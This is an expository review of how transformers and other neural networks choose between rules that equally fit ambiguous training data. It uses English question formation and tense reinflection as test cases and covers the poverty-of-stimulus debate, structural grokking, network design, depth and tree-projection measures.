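# Which rule a transformer learns when several fit its training data, from syntax to goals

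## The problem and its test case in English syntax

Underspecification occurs in machine learning when several rules fit the training data and objective equally well but disagree on other inputs. The learner (here, a neural network together with its training procedure) still ends up with one of these rules, so its behavior on unfamiliar inputs depends on something other than the examples it saw.

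Researchers have studied the problem most closely in how English forms yes/no questions. These questions follow a rule about sentence structure, but most of the questions people hear also fit a simpler rule about word order. Linguists were debating how children tell the two rules apart long before anyone tested modern neural networks on them. The same problem arises when several goals would earn an agent the same reward in training, and learning the wrong one is called goal misgeneralization.

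Let P be the distribution that produces the training inputs, and let f and g be functions from inputs to outputs. P leaves the choice between f and g open if f(x) = g(x) for every input x that P can produce, but f(x) ≠ g(x) for some other input. Training reduces the loss, which is the average penalty for wrong outputs over inputs from P. Since f and g give the same outputs on all of those inputs, they have the same loss. More data from P cannot distinguish them, because they agree on that data too. Distinguishing them requires a disambiguating example, which is one on which they differ.

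A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to favor f or g, apart from the evidence in its data. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, give the example of a learner who sees a blue triangle and hears that it is a "blick". One learner will go by shape and call a red triangle a blick, while another will go by color and call a blue square a blick. Both choices fit the evidence. In a neural network, the bias could come from the architecture, the initial weights, the order of the examples, the optimization procedure or a penalty on large weights. Because the term covers all of these, saying that a network has a bias toward some rule doesn't explain why it favors that rule.

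### Transformers and next-word training

Most of the experiments that follow use a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words in these experiments, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. A small network then processes the result at each position separately. In next-word training, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The network uses the final vector at each position to compute the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next.

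For a text of n tokens s₁, …, sₙ, the loss is

−log p(s) = −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1, …, n.

Each term is zero if the network gave the actual next word a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability shrinks. After each batch of examples, training shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) writes out the loss for the statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" followed by its question. Including punctuation and a marker word indicating that a question should follow, the pair has 21 tokens, so the loss has 21 terms. The choice of auxiliary first matters at the twelfth token, the opening word of the question, where the network has to predict "does".

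This procedure does not label subjects, main clauses or phrase boundaries. Ahuja and colleagues use small transformers, with six layers and 512-dimensional vectors. Training starts from random weights, so the models cannot have already learned a rule from earlier exposure to English.

### Two tasks, each with two rules

An auxiliary is a helping verb such as "does" or "can". *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) gives the example "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which has two auxiliaries. "Does" belongs to the main clause, and "do" belongs to the relative clause "that do wait", which modifies "the dogs". A speaker following the linear rule forms a question by moving the first auxiliary to the front, while a speaker following the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, wherever it stands. This example is ambiguous because both rules move "does"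 and produce the same question, "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the relative clause modifies the subject and so comes before the main auxiliary, "does". This makes "doesn't" the first auxiliary. The linear rule yields "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", which no English speaker would accept. The hierarchical rule yields "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" When the subject contains no clause, the first auxiliary is the main one, so both rules produce the same question.

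The second task, tense reinflection, turns a past-tense sentence into the present. English past-tense verbs look the same with singular and plural subjects, so the learner has to find the noun that determines whether "smiled" becomes "smiles" or "smile". The linear rule matches the verb to the most recent noun, and the hierarchical rule matches it to the subject. Both rules give "smiles" for "My zebra behind the peacock smiled", because both nouns are singular. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the linear rule gives "smile" and the hierarchical rule gives "smiles".

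| Input | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |
| My zebra behind the peacock smiled. | My zebra behind the peacock smiles. | My zebra behind the peacock smiles. |
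| My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | My zebra behind the peacocks smile. | My zebra behind the peacocks smiles. |

McCoy and colleagues added the second task in 2020 as a check on the first. A network might front the right auxiliary because of something specific to questions, such as the frequency of certain word sequences. A general bias toward hierarchical rules should appear in both tasks.

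The hierarchical rule is correct only because English works that way. A learner that had seen only ambiguous pairs would have no reason to consider the linear rule wrong.

### How the datasets work

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) introduced the question-formation data in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*. They wrote a context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences out of phrases, for a 66-word fragment of English. Its sentences have a relative clause on the subject, one on the object, or none. They left only one kind of example out of the training data, questions formed from sentences with a relative clause on the subject. The two rules give different results only on these questions.

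The 2020 version, which the transformer experiments use, has 100,000 training examples. Half are transformation pairs, each a statement followed by its question. The other half are copying pairs, in which the network repeats the statement. A marker word at the end of the input indicates which task to do. Without the copying pairs, the training data would contain no evidence that English allows a relative clause on a subject, so a network might fail the test because the sentences were unfamiliar rather than because it had learned the wrong rule. Copying moves no auxiliary, so these pairs fit both rules, but the center-embedded sentences they add to the training data turn out to affect which rule a network learns.

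The tense data are built the same way. In the pairs that change the tense, the subject and the most recent noun are both singular or both plural. The copying pairs repeat past-tense sentences, including some in which the two nouns differ in number, but the past-tense verb has the same form whichever noun it agrees with.

The network is tested in two ways after training. The in-distribution test uses new sentences of the same kinds as the training set. The out-of-distribution test, also called the generalization set, uses the kind withheld from training. McCoy and colleagues gave each test 10,000 examples. They removed items from the question-formation generalization set if both auxiliaries were the same word, because the start of the question would not show which one the network moved. They also removed items in which one auxiliary was singular and the other plural, because the network could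 find the right one by matching it to the subject's number, without using clause structure. The auxiliaries are "do", "don't", "does" and "doesn't", so the remaining items have pairs such as "does" and "doesn't".

On the in-distribution test, the network has to get the whole sentence right. That standard was too strict for the test on withheld questions, at least with the recurrent networks (an older type that reads a sentence word by word) used in the first experiments. In 2018 the best architecture produced only about 13% of these questions without error, because networks also dropped words, repeated them or swapped similar ones. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word, which is the fronted auxiliary and is enough to tell the rules apart. In the 2020 experiments, most models began the question with one of the sentence's two auxiliaries more than 98% of the time, so a low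 score almost always means the model followed the linear rule. For tense reinflection, the equivalent measure is main-verb accuracy, the share of test sentences in which the main verb is correct.

A learner that always follows the linear rule scores 100% on the in-distribution test, where that rule gives the correct answer to every item, and 0% on the generalization set, where it always gives the wrong one. A learner that picked one of the two auxiliaries at random would score about 50%. A score of 0% is therefore as systematic as a score of 100%, and it comes from consistently applying a rule other than the English one. Scores in between are harder to interpret, because they can come from guessing, from a network that applies different rules to different sentences, or from averaging over several networks that each follow one rule.

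There are other candidates besides these two rules. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a rule relating the question to the last auxiliary in the statement would have passed one of the paper's tests. The training set described above excludes that rule, since the last auxiliary in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" is "do". But it allows a rule such as "front the first auxiliary that does not directly follow 'who' or 'that'". This rule does not refer to clauses, yet it fits the ambiguous questions and gives the right answer for the unicorn who doesn't sing. It fails on a subject like "the walruses that the newt does confuse", a type that the 2018 grammar also produces. High accuracy on the generalization set is therefore good evidence for the hierarchical rule to the extent that the test sentences vary, but weaker evidence about any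 single type of sentence.

### The argument over children

The linguist Noam Chomsky used the same pair of rules in the 1970s to argue that part of grammar is innate. He claimed that children rarely if ever hear questions that would show which rule is correct, yet all learners of English arrive at the hierarchical one. He concluded that children must start with a constraint that leads them to consider only rules based on structure. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, where the stimulus is the language a child hears.

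Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested the second claim. Thirty children aged three to five played a game in which they asked questions to a doll of the *Star Wars* character Jabba the Hutt. An experimenter prompted them with "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The children produced 168 questions of this kind. Although 40% were ungrammatical, none contained the error that the linear rule would produce, "Is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

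That zero is striking, but the design limits what we can conclude from it. The most common error, 39 of the 67, was an extra auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" All but one of the test sentences had "is" in both clauses, so we cannot tell from the first word of such a question which "is" the child had in mind. The network experiments later removed this ambiguity by requiring two different auxiliaries. Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment on the nature of these errors and held that the results as a whole supported Chomsky.

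Critics have challenged both premises and the inference. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, examined four standard cases of the argument and found that none held up. For questions, they showed that disambiguating examples appear in the *Wall Street Journal*, in literature and arguably in speech to children. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied with a quantitative comparison that they said shows such examples are too rare to be sufficient. The reply looks strong on frequency, since Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery (2020), in *Teaching the unlearnable*, cite a search of about three million utterances addressed to children that found only one question of the relevant type.

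Scarce direct evidence does not prove that children have an innate constraint, since they might learn to form the right questions another way. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, observed that simple recurrent networks also avoid the error Crain and Nakayama looked for, by picking up surface patterns in the input. McCoy and colleagues thought in 2018 that later work had convincingly undercut the earliest of those network results. Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery proposed that children combine two patterns they hear often, a simple question such as "Is the bird cleaning?" and a noun phrase such as "the bird who's sad". They trained 61 children on both patterns and compared them with 61 who practiced the question with simpler noun phrases. The groups did not differ overall, perhaps because many children could already form complex questions, so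 the proposal remains largely untested.

Yedetore and colleagues trained transformers and another type of network on 9.6 million words of speech to North American children, then had them rank six versions of each question. More than 70% of the time, the version that a network rated most probable followed linear order at least in part. The words alone do not seem to be enough for a general-purpose network to learn the correct rule. Children may need Chomsky's constraint, or they may rely on information that transcripts omit, such as intonation and the scene in front of them.

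The artificial datasets avoid the dispute over what children hear. Their training questions contain no example that distinguishes between the rules, so Chomsky's first premise holds by construction, and the experimenter can vary the learner and see which rule it acquires. If a network learned the hierarchical rule under those conditions, that would show that a learner can do so without a built-in constraint on rules, but not whether children do.

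### The same problem across machine learning

Question formation is an unusually clean case because the two rules are known and agree perfectly on the training questions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) states the problem more generally, without requiring perfect agreement. It calls a training pipeline underspecified if the pipeline could return many different functions with near-optimal loss on the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those functions behave differently outside that distribution. A pipeline that responds only to performance on the training distribution cannot distinguish between them, even if one is exactly what the developers wanted.

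D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong rule fits the training data better than the right one. For example, one system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so the best-scoring function had to use them. When the problem is underspecified, a function with the desired behavior scores just as well as the one the model learned.

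A model of an epidemic shows how large the consequences can be. In the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D determine how the number of infected people, I, changes:

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where S is the number still susceptible and N the whole population. Early on almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal that difference and nothing more about the two numbers. Suppose the rate is 0.1 per day. A transmission rate of 0.2 with an infectious period of ten days fits, and so does a rate of 0.6 with a period of two days. In the first case about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, in the second about 1.5%. Which forecast comes out of the fitting procedure depends on where the procedure happened to start.

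The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. On ordinary test images the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large, but on photographs of objects in unusual settings it was only about double that on ordinary images. They also trained 100 versions of a system that scores how similar two sentences are, all built on the language model BERT. The versions matched human ratings about equally well, but the correlation between the gender associations of professions in their scores and employment statistics ranged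 from 0.3 to 0.7.

D'Amour and colleagues describe the function that such a pipeline returns as an arbitrary choice among the near-optimal ones. That description fits when the choice depends on the seed, but it fits less well when the learner has a strong inductive bias. Such a learner may arrive at the same rule from every seed, even though the data still do not determine which rule it learns. Retraining with new seeds would then show no variation, even if the rule were the wrong one, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their procedure a conservative indicator. To detect a bias that appears with every seed, someone has to know the competing rules in advance and write test items on which they differ, which is easy to do for English questions.

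## How long the model is trained

In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained transformers on ambiguous data for four grammatical tasks. The networks mostly followed a linear rule in each task, which suggested that transformers in general prefer linear rules. Two years later, another group overturned that claim by training transformers on the question and tense data long after in-distribution accuracy had stopped rising. Many of those networks ended up with the hierarchical rule, although training time explains only part of the difference between the two results.

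### The negative result

Petty and Frank used sequence-to-sequence transformers, in which one part of the network processes the statement and another produces the output. The networks were small, with three layers and 128-dimensional vectors. They trained each network for at most 100 epochs (passes through the training data), stopping early once performance on held-out validation data no longer improved. They trained each type of network from ten seeds and reported the median.

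Every type of network learned the question task, getting at least 95% of in-distribution outputs exactly right. On the generalization set, the transformers' median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, with almost no variation between seeds, so they had learned the linear rule about as thoroughly as the test can measure. The best recurrent network reached a median of 32.9%. Changing the learning rate did not alter the pattern.

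Results were similar on tense reinflection and two new tasks. The first new task was to negate a sentence such as "The bird will sing because the cat will swim". Putting "not" after the first auxiliary works there, but it negates the wrong clause in "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing". Networks of every type made that mistake nearly every time. The second was to work out who sees whom in "The boy by the king sees himself". The transformers usually took "himself" to mean the king, the nearest noun before the verb, whereas one recurrent network without attention chose the boy in 65.8% of cases. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers do well on grammatical benchmarks mainly because they learn from huge training sets, and that their architecture does not favor hierarchical rules.

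### Training past the plateau

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained decoder-only transformers, which predict each next word with a single stack of layers. They used ten seeds at each of five depths and trained every network for 300,000 steps, regardless of its validation accuracy. Accuracy on the generalization set kept rising long after in-distribution accuracy had leveled off. They called this late improvement structural grokking.

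The size of the effect depends on the baseline. Earlier papers had reported accuracies below 20% on these datasets, but their networks also differed from the new ones in architecture, training objective and depth. Murty and colleagues also compared each new network's accuracy at the point where early stopping would have ended the run with its accuracy at the end. This comparison is cleaner because only training time differs.

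| Runs | Question formation | Tense reinflection |
|---|---|---|
| Petty and Frank, early stopping, median of 10 seeds | 0.03% | mostly linear answers |
| Murty and colleagues, at the early-stopping point, mean of 10 seeds | under 40% | under 50% |
| Murty and colleagues, after 300,000 steps, mean of 10 seeds | just under 90% | just under 80% |

Longer training therefore added roughly 50 points on questions and 30 on tense. These are averages for the depth that worked best on each task, so they describe transformers with a well-chosen depth, not typical ones.

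Training time cannot account for the difference between the first two rows, since early stopping applies to both. Petty and Frank allowed up to 100 epochs, whereas the 300,000-step experiment took only 24 when Ahuja and colleagues repeated it with eight examples per step. Ahuja and colleagues also trained sequence-to-sequence transformers for 300,000 steps, and none of the five seeds learned the hierarchical rule for English questions. The training objective, rather than training time, may therefore explain much of the original failure.

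Murty and colleagues saw the same late rise on a third task, which involves no English. The network reads strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep, and has to predict which type closes next, which is always the type of the most recent bracket still open. The generalization set contains strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets never occurred in training, and they scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after the bracket they close. The networks trained for 400,000 steps, and accuracy on the new patterns improved well after in-distribution accuracy had leveled off.

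In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a different bracket task, training 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Each training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could classify it correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal counts but were not properly nested, so the two rules gave different answers. Networks that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had mastered the training distribution, while the counting rule generally took less time to stabilize.

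### Why early stopping hides the change

Early stopping ends training when accuracy stops improving on validation examples, which the network hasn't trained on. It normally guards against overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its training examples and gets worse on new ones. In these experiments, however, the validation examples are all ambiguous, so either rule scores 100% on them. Switching from one rule to the other therefore doesn't change validation accuracy, and early stopping will end the run before a late switch can happen.

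Validating on disambiguating examples would reveal a change of rule during training, but the experimenter would then be using the correct answers to decide when to stop. The experiment would no longer show which rule the network learns from ambiguous data alone. Training for a fixed number of steps avoids that problem, although the number still matters if the network changes rules.

### Structural and classic grokking

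The word "grokking" comes from experiments on arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on equations such as a ÷ b = c in arithmetic modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained the network on half of all possible equations. The network got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed little sign of generalizing until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly all the answers right.

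In this classic form, the network first memorizes its training examples and later learns a rule that also works on unseen ones. The held-out equations come from the same distribution as the training equations, so an ordinary validation set shows both the early failure and the late success. In structural grokking, the network can already handle new sentences of the familiar kinds before the late change, which it could not do by memorizing individual training sentences. Qin and colleagues therefore describe the change as a move from the linear rule to the hierarchical one. Murty and colleagues called it a shift from memorization to generalization, but that description fits the arithmetic experiments better than their own. Results from early in training also favor the two-rule account. After about 9,000 steps, the networks that Ahuja and colleagues tracked scored only about 5% on the generalization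 set, close to the 0% that the linear rule would produce.

### Why a network generalizes late

Most explanations concern the classic form. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training procedures add to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2)‖w‖²,

where w is the list of all the network's weights, ‖w‖ is its length as a vector and α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every training answer is correct, the network can lower the prediction loss by giving those answers higher probabilities. This usually requires larger weights, which the penalty discourages.

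A network may contain two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both produce the right training answers, one by memorizing and the other by generalizing. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it can support confident answers with small weights. Relying more on the efficient circuit lowers the total loss, even when training accuracy cannot improve further. Grokking, or delayed generalization, occurs if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn. The network then relies mostly on the memorizing circuit at first and gradually shifts to the generalizing one. In a simple simulation, the delay disappeared when both circuits were learned at the same speed, and generalization never occurred when the generalizing circuit was less efficient.

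This account also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorizing circuit has to store each additional example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a circuit that computes the right answer does not have to change. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had generalized would return to memorizing if trained further on a small enough dataset, and their experiments confirmed it.

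The late change can be gradual inside the network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how small transformers perform modular addition and divided training into three continuous phases. The network first memorizes the training data, then builds up the mechanism that generalizes, and finally removes the memorizing components.

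Weight decay is not essential to the delay. It greatly reduced the amount of data that Power and colleagues needed, but they used none in the million-step division run described above. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, show how the delay can arise without it in a model simple enough to solve. The input contains one weak feature that always determines the label and many noise features that match the training labels only by chance. The learner quickly fits the noise features. Let c be the contribution of the informative feature, which should reach 1. Once the noise weights have adjusted, c changes approximately as

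dc/dt = 2εq·c(1 − c) − 2λc,

where ε is the strength of the informative feature, λ is the weight decay and q is roughly the share of the label variation that the noise features cannot fit. Growth is proportional to c itself, so it starts slowly from a small initial value, and a weak feature slows it further. Without weight decay, c still approaches 1. With weight decay it levels off at 1 − λ/(εq), or falls to zero if λ is at least εq. Strong weight decay can therefore prevent the late generalization that it is often said to cause.

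These accounts only partly apply to syntax. A hierarchical rule might be slower to learn and more efficient, which would produce a late switch. But the argument from dataset size does not apply directly, because the linear rule already answers every additional ambiguous question correctly without storing anything more. Something else, perhaps the other sentences in the training set, would have to make the linear rule less efficient. The evidence on weights also gives these accounts little support. Murty and colleagues found that weight norms grew at every depth, whether or not the networks generalized hierarchically. In Li and colleagues' parentheses experiments, weight decay favored nesting in two-layer networks but counting in one-layer and three-layer ones.

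### Whether a late rise means a new mechanism

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a late rise in accuracy marks the point when a network learns the right method. It used questions that combine two facts. For example, a network might learn that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, and then be tested on the year Barack's wife was born. The training set included 40,000 invented facts of this kind, each stated individually, but 5% of them appeared in none of its combined questions. The test questions used those facts.

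The network mastered its training questions after about 100,000 steps, but its accuracy on the test questions stabilized only after a million. He and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers to see whether the network identified the linking person (Michelle, in the example) before it answered. It already did so for the familiar facts early in training. They then trained a second network on additional questions that paired each left-out fact with a familiar one. This network learned to combine the left-out facts with one another within 300,000 steps, without a long delay, and it identified the linking person in the same way. He and colleagues concluded that during the long wait, the first network had gradually extended its existing method of reasoning to facts it had little practice with, rather than learning a new method.

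Another training set, which included the left-out facts only as the second step of a combined question, produced what He and colleagues call fake grokking. Accuracy on the test questions rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but the network did not reach its answers by identifying the linking person. When they taught it new facts, it memorized them but could not combine them with old ones. Even the networks that used the intended method could use a new fact as the first step, but not as the second without much more training or data.

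These experiments used transformers that apply the same weights in every layer, on a task with no equivalent of the linear rule, so they do not show what happens inside a network that learns to form questions. They do show that an accuracy curve is not enough to identify a mechanism, and the syntax experiments give some reason for the same caution. Murty and colleagues measured how closely each network's computation followed a tree. The computation became more tree-like during training in every network, including those that never generalized hierarchically. "Structural grokking" is a sound name for a late change in behavior, but it should not imply that hierarchical structure first appears in the network then.

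### Runs that never switch

Longer training makes the hierarchical rule more common but doesn't guarantee it. After 300,000 steps, Ahuja and colleagues found an average accuracy of about 75% on both English tasks, with some of their five seeds at 100% and others well below. Murty and colleagues counted the seeds whose accuracy passed 80% at any point in training. Most seeds did at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks. This count can include networks whose accuracy later fell.

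A model can fall back to low generalization accuracy after reaching a high score. Qin and colleagues trained networks from 50 seeds for 300,000 steps and measured generalization accuracy every 2,000 steps. Some runs settled at 0%, some settled at 100%, and others kept swinging between high and low scores, even though in-distribution accuracy remained stable in all of them. The final score of an unstable run therefore depends partly on when training ends. Qin and colleagues attribute both the delay and the instability to training sets that mix sentences favoring each rule.

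The nesting rule was even rarer. Of the 270 networks that Li and colleagues trained, only 28 followed it on at least 90% of the disambiguating strings, and three followed it on every string. Sixty-six networks followed the counting rule on every string.

A network that has generalized may later stop. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that stopped generalizing after about ten million steps without weight decay, although the training data had not changed. No one has run the syntax experiments for nearly that long, so a network that still follows the linear rule after 300,000 steps might switch later, and one that follows the hierarchical rule might not keep it.

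## How the network is built

The experiments on training time compared networks that also differed in design, so they don't show how much design matters. To measure this, researchers keep the ambiguous sentences fixed and change one part of the network at a time. McCoy and colleagues did this in 2020 with more than 3,500 recurrent networks. They used early stopping, so some networks might have switched rules with more training.

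### Recurrent units and attention

A recurrent network has a hidden state, a vector that it updates after each word. In these experiments, an encoder reads the statement and passes its last hidden state to a decoder, which writes the output word by word. The recurrent unit is the formula for the update. A simple recurrent network (SRN) computes the new state directly from the old state and the next word. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM) add gates, learned multipliers that control how much old information the network keeps at each step. The LSTM also has a second vector, the cell state.

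Without attention, the decoder gets information about the statement only from the encoder's last state. With attention, it receives a weighted sum of all the encoder's states at each decoding step. In location-based attention, the weights depend only on the decoder, not on what is at each position in the statement. In content-based attention, they also depend on the encoder's states.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
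|---|---|---|
| SRN, location-based attention | 43% | 0% |
| SRN, content-based attention | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, content-based attention | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| LSTM, location-based attention | 5% | 0% |
| LSTM, content-based attention | 1% | 0% |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 5% | 5% |
| GRU reading the correct parse as brackets | 35% | 0% |
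| Tree-structured GRU, right-branching trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-structured GRU, correct trees | 99% | 94% |

These are median scores on the generalization sets over 100 seeds. The SRN without attention is missing because it failed the in-distribution test, which makes its generalization score meaningless.

On questions, the effect of attention depended on the recurrent unit. Moving from location-based to content-based attention raised the SRN's score by 21 points and lowered the GRU's by 61. The SRN with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90% across seeds.

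The gap between the GRU and the LSTM is surprising, because engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. McCoy and colleagues traced part of it to a detail of the arithmetic. The LSTM updates its cell state as

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ,

where gₜ is new information between −1 and 1, and the gates fₜ and iₜ lie between 0 and 1. If both gates stay near 1, the cell state can grow with every word, which makes it a counter. A counter keeps track of position in the sentence, and that might make a linear rule easier to learn. The GRU takes a weighted average of old and new information instead, so its values never leave the range from −1 to 1. McCoy and colleagues divided the LSTM's two gates by their sum, which turns its update into an average as well. With location-based attention, its score on questions rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

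On the tense task, every network that processed the sentence as a plain sequence scored 4% or less, so the earlier results don't show a general bias toward hierarchical rules. Whatever led the GRU with location-based attention to choose the right auxiliary was specific to questions.

### Networks that compute along a tree

A tree-structured network combines vectors in the order that phrases combine. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the encoder builds a vector for the relative clause, merges it with the rest of the subject, and then merges the subject with the predicate. The decoder does the reverse, splitting one vector for the whole output into two and repeating this until it reaches single words.

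When given the correct tree for every sentence, only this design followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. It wrote 69% of the withheld questions without error, while every other network wrote close to none correctly. The decoder seems to matter more than the encoder, since a tree-structured encoder with an ordinary decoder scored only 13% on questions. An ordinary encoder with a tree-structured decoder scored 90%, but that figure is hard to interpret because the network failed the in-distribution test.

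The network needs the correct trees to learn the hierarchical rule. When McCoy and colleagues retrained it on right-branching trees, which join each word to everything after it, it learned the linear rule on both tasks. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) likewise found that, in models trained on natural text, trivial left- or right-branching trees gave significantly worse syntactic generalization than real ones. The ordered-neurons LSTM, whose restricted updates are meant to make it form its own implicit tree, also learned the linear rule. Supplying the correct parse as brackets in the text was not enough for an ordinary GRU, which reached 35% on questions and 0% on tense.

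A likely reason is that in a correct tree, the route from the top to the main auxiliary stays the same however long the subject is, because a subject with a relative clause is still one branch. In a right-branching tree, the route gets one step longer with every word before the auxiliary, so the tree contains no information beyond word order. Brackets mark the phrases, but the network still processes them one symbol at a time and has to learn what they are for.

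DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, point out that the correct parse shaped the successful network's computation on both the input and output sides. A child forming a question has no such guide to the structure of the answer. The result therefore shows that correct trees are sufficient when someone supplies them, but leaves open whether a network could find a suitable structure by itself.

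### Depth

Some transformers switched to the hierarchical rule late in training, which suggested that a network can learn that rule without being given syntax trees. How many switched depended on the number of layers. Murty and colleagues' grokking experiments tested networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers. On both tasks, the share of seeds that passed 80% accuracy was low at 2 and 10 layers and high in between.

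With only ten seeds per depth, the location of the peak is approximate. If half of all runs at some depth succeed, a sample of ten will contain three to seven successes about nine times out of ten. The difference between the middle and extreme depths is too large for this noise to explain, but the ranking of neighboring depths may be unreliable. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which studies question formation in transformers of three to six layers, uses 80 seeds per configuration and treats the outcome as bimodal, with runs clustering at two levels of accuracy.

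The curve could also partly explain Petty and Frank's negative result, since their transformers had only three layers. It does not establish a best depth for transformers in general. In Li and colleagues' parentheses classifiers, for instance, the effect of depth was linked to weight decay.

### Measuring how tree-like a transformer is

To find out what distinguished the depths that worked, Murty and colleagues compared three properties of the trained networks: the size of the weights, the sparsity of attention (how much each position's attention is concentrated on a few others) and a score for how closely the computation resembles a tree.

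The score comes from an earlier paper, *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts from the fact that a tree-structured encoder computes the vector for a phrase only from the words inside it, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing" gets the same vector whatever the rest of the sentence contains. In a transformer, attention can also bring in information from distant words, but training might lead the transformer to behave as if each phrase's vector depended only on its own words.

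To check, they take a span p, which is any run of neighboring words, and compute two vectors for it. One, vₚ, combines the final vectors of the span's words when the transformer reads the whole sentence. The other, uₚ, combines them when a mask prevents those words from attending to anything outside the span. (In practice the mask often applies only above a certain layer, because this produced better trees.) If the two vectors point in the same direction, the context made no difference, as in a real tree-structured network. The cost of fitting a tree T to a sentence S is then

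D(S, T) = Σ d(vₚ, uₚ), summed over the phrases p in T,

where d is the cosine distance, which is zero for vectors that point the same way. A search over possible trees finds one with a low cost, T*, without any outside information about English grammar. Murty and colleagues proved that the lowest costs, added up over all sentences, set an upper limit on the error of the best tree-structured imitation of the transformer. The score is the average over sentences of

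(mean of D(S, T) over random trees T) − D(S, T*).

The subtraction is needed because a network that ignored context altogether would fit every tree perfectly, and so would look completely tree-like. After the subtraction, its score is zero, because no tree fits it better than any other.

In the depth experiments, this score was highest at the depth that generalized best on each task, and lower in shallower and deeper networks. The other two properties, small weights and sparse attention, were strongest in the shallowest networks, which failed to learn the hierarchical rule. The two candidate rules differ in which words the network combines with which, and neither weight size nor attention sparsity depends on that.

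Still, a high score does not guarantee that a network has learned the hierarchical rule, because the score measures fit to whichever tree suits the network best. The recurrent network with right-branching trees computed strictly along a tree but learned the linear rule. The comparison across depths is also only a correlation, so some other effect of depth might produce both the tree-like computation and the hierarchical rule.

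Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025) strengthened the case with an intervention. In *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, they trained four-layer transformers on the same two tasks with an extra loss term. An automatic parser divided the training sentences into phrases. The extra term pushed the vectors in two of one layer's eight attention heads to represent each phrase independently of the words around it, so that the divisions that best separated the vectors would match the parser's. The trained model is an ordinary transformer that needs no parse to answer a question.

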